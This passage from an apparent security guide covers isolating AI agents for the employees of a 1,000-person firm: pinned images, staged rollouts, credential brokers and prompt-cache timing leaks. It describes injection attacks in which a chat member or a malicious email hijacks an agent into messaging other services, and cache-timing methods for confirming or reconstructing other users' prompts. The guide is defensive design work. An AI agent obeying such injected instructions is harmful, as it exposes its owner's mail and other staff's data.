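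In group chats, OpenClaw's agent normally responds only in groups the owner has listed, and only when someone mentions it. But OpenClaw's *Security* notes that an agent with the messaging tool can by default write to other conversations, including those on other services. A member of a football club's chat could trick the agent into sending a message to the owner's employer on Slack. The owner can restrict the agent to the current conversation. Giving the club an agent with no access to the owner's mail would be safer still.

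### Common images and updates

Separate virtual machines offer little protection if the firm installs the same malicious program in all of them. UNU can update every workspace by changing one version number, so a bad release would reach everyone as quickly as a security fix.

By default, Fleet starts cells from the image labelled "latest". Two cells created a week apart may therefore run different versions, and the administrator may not know what changed. OpenClaw lets the firm pin an image by its digest, or hash, so it can test one image and be sure every employee gets the same one.

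During an upgrade, Fleet replaces a cell's container and waits about a minute for the new gateway to respond. If it doesn't, Fleet restores the old container. This check catches an image that crashes, but it wouldn't catch one that works normally while copying mail to an attacker.

The firm could give a new version to 10 employees first, then to 100, and to the other 890 a few days later. If the first group finds a problem, the other 990 people avoid it. But a slow rollout leaves those 990 exposed for longer when the update fixes a flaw that attackers already use, so the firm needs a faster procedure for urgent fixes. The first group should include people with different jobs, because a problem with calendar invitations might not show up among ten programmers.

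### Timing leaks from prompt caches

The agents also share a model server, where an unusually quick reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening text.

Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether API providers share cached prompts between customers in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They sent prompts from one account, repeated them from another and compared the response times with those for new prompts. Eight of the 17 providers they tested appeared to cache prompts, and seven of those, including OpenAI, shared the cache across customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported this. Because the researchers wrote all the prompts themselves, the audit showed only that an attacker could confirm a correct guess, which is much easier than reading an unknown prompt. In *I Know What You Asked* (2025), Wu, Zhang and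 colleagues reconstructed other users' prompts on a test server by guessing them one token at a time.

OpenAI now states in its documentation that it does not share prompt caches between organisations. Anthropic announced that from February 2026 its API would also separate caches by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. These measures protect the firm from other customers, but they don't separate its employees from each other if all 1,000 agents use one account and one workspace.

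An employee would still have trouble exploiting this. To test a guess about the payroll officer's message, the intern has to reproduce everything that comes before it in her prompt. Their agents may share the same standing instructions and tool list, but if her agent's memory comes next, he would have to guess that exactly. It would be easier if the harness put a document straight after the shared instructions, because someone with an early draft of a redundancy notice could then check whether a manager's agent had recently read the same draft. Either of them would also need a way to send the model a prompt of their choosing, without their own agent adding anything to it.

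The firm can prevent the leak by putting a different secret value at the start of each employee's prompts, so that no two employees' prompts match. vLLM, an open-source model server, has an option called a cache salt that does much the same without changing the prompt. With either method, the server can no longer reuse one agent's processing for another. If the common instructions are 10,000 tokens long, the server has to process them once for each of the 1,000 employees, or 10 million tokens instead of 10,000, and again whenever the saved values expire. The firm could avoid most of this extra processing by separating only the payroll department and the directors. For other employees, the leak is probably a minor risk compared with a hijacked mailbox.

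### The firm of 1,000

The firm could combine these designs by giving each employee a virtual machine and keeping credentials in a broker outside it.

| | Separate for each employee | Common to many or all |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | A virtual machine, with temporary sandboxes inside | Physical servers and the hypervisor |
| State | Memory, files, history and personal skills | The storage system and its backups |
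| Authority | Her delegated sign-in and her agent's own identity | The identity provider and the credential broker |
| Network | Her own connection and a log of its use | The outgoing proxy and its list of destinations |
| Software | Her settings | The image and its updates |
| Model | Her conversations | The model server and, unless the firm separates it, the prompt cache |
| Administration | Approval of her own agent's riskier actions | The people and programs that start, update and repair the machines |

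Suppose the firm puts 100 virtual machines on each of ten servers. The damage from a failure then depends on where it happens:

| Failure | Who is affected |
|---|---|
| A malicious email hijacks one agent | One employee, and anyone whose data she can open |
| An attacker also escapes from the virtual machine | Up to 100 employees on that server |
| The firm installs a malicious update everywhere at once | All 1,000 |
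| The model server stops working | All 1,000 lose their agents, but nobody's data leaks |
| An attacker takes over the account that deploys images | All 1,000 |

Where the firm places its agents affects how much damage an escape can do. If the payroll officer's machine shares a server with those of 99 employees who read strangers' mail all day, an attacker can hijack any of those employees' agents and try to reach hers. The firm should put the agents of people with the most sensitive data on separate servers.

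The account that deploys images is the most dangerous single point of failure. An attacker who controls it can install a modified agent in every virtual machine without having to break out of one. The credential broker would keep them from copying passwords, but the modified agents could still send it requests that look legitimate. Taking over the identity provider would be about as bad, since the attacker could sign in as any employee.

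The firm can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve each image and by having the servers accept only approved digests. No one who approves images should also control the broker or be able to change the logs. For perhaps 20 people, such as the directors and the payroll staff, the firm could use separate servers with separate administrators. A takeover of the main deployment account would then reach the other 980 agents, but not the ones that can open the salary file.
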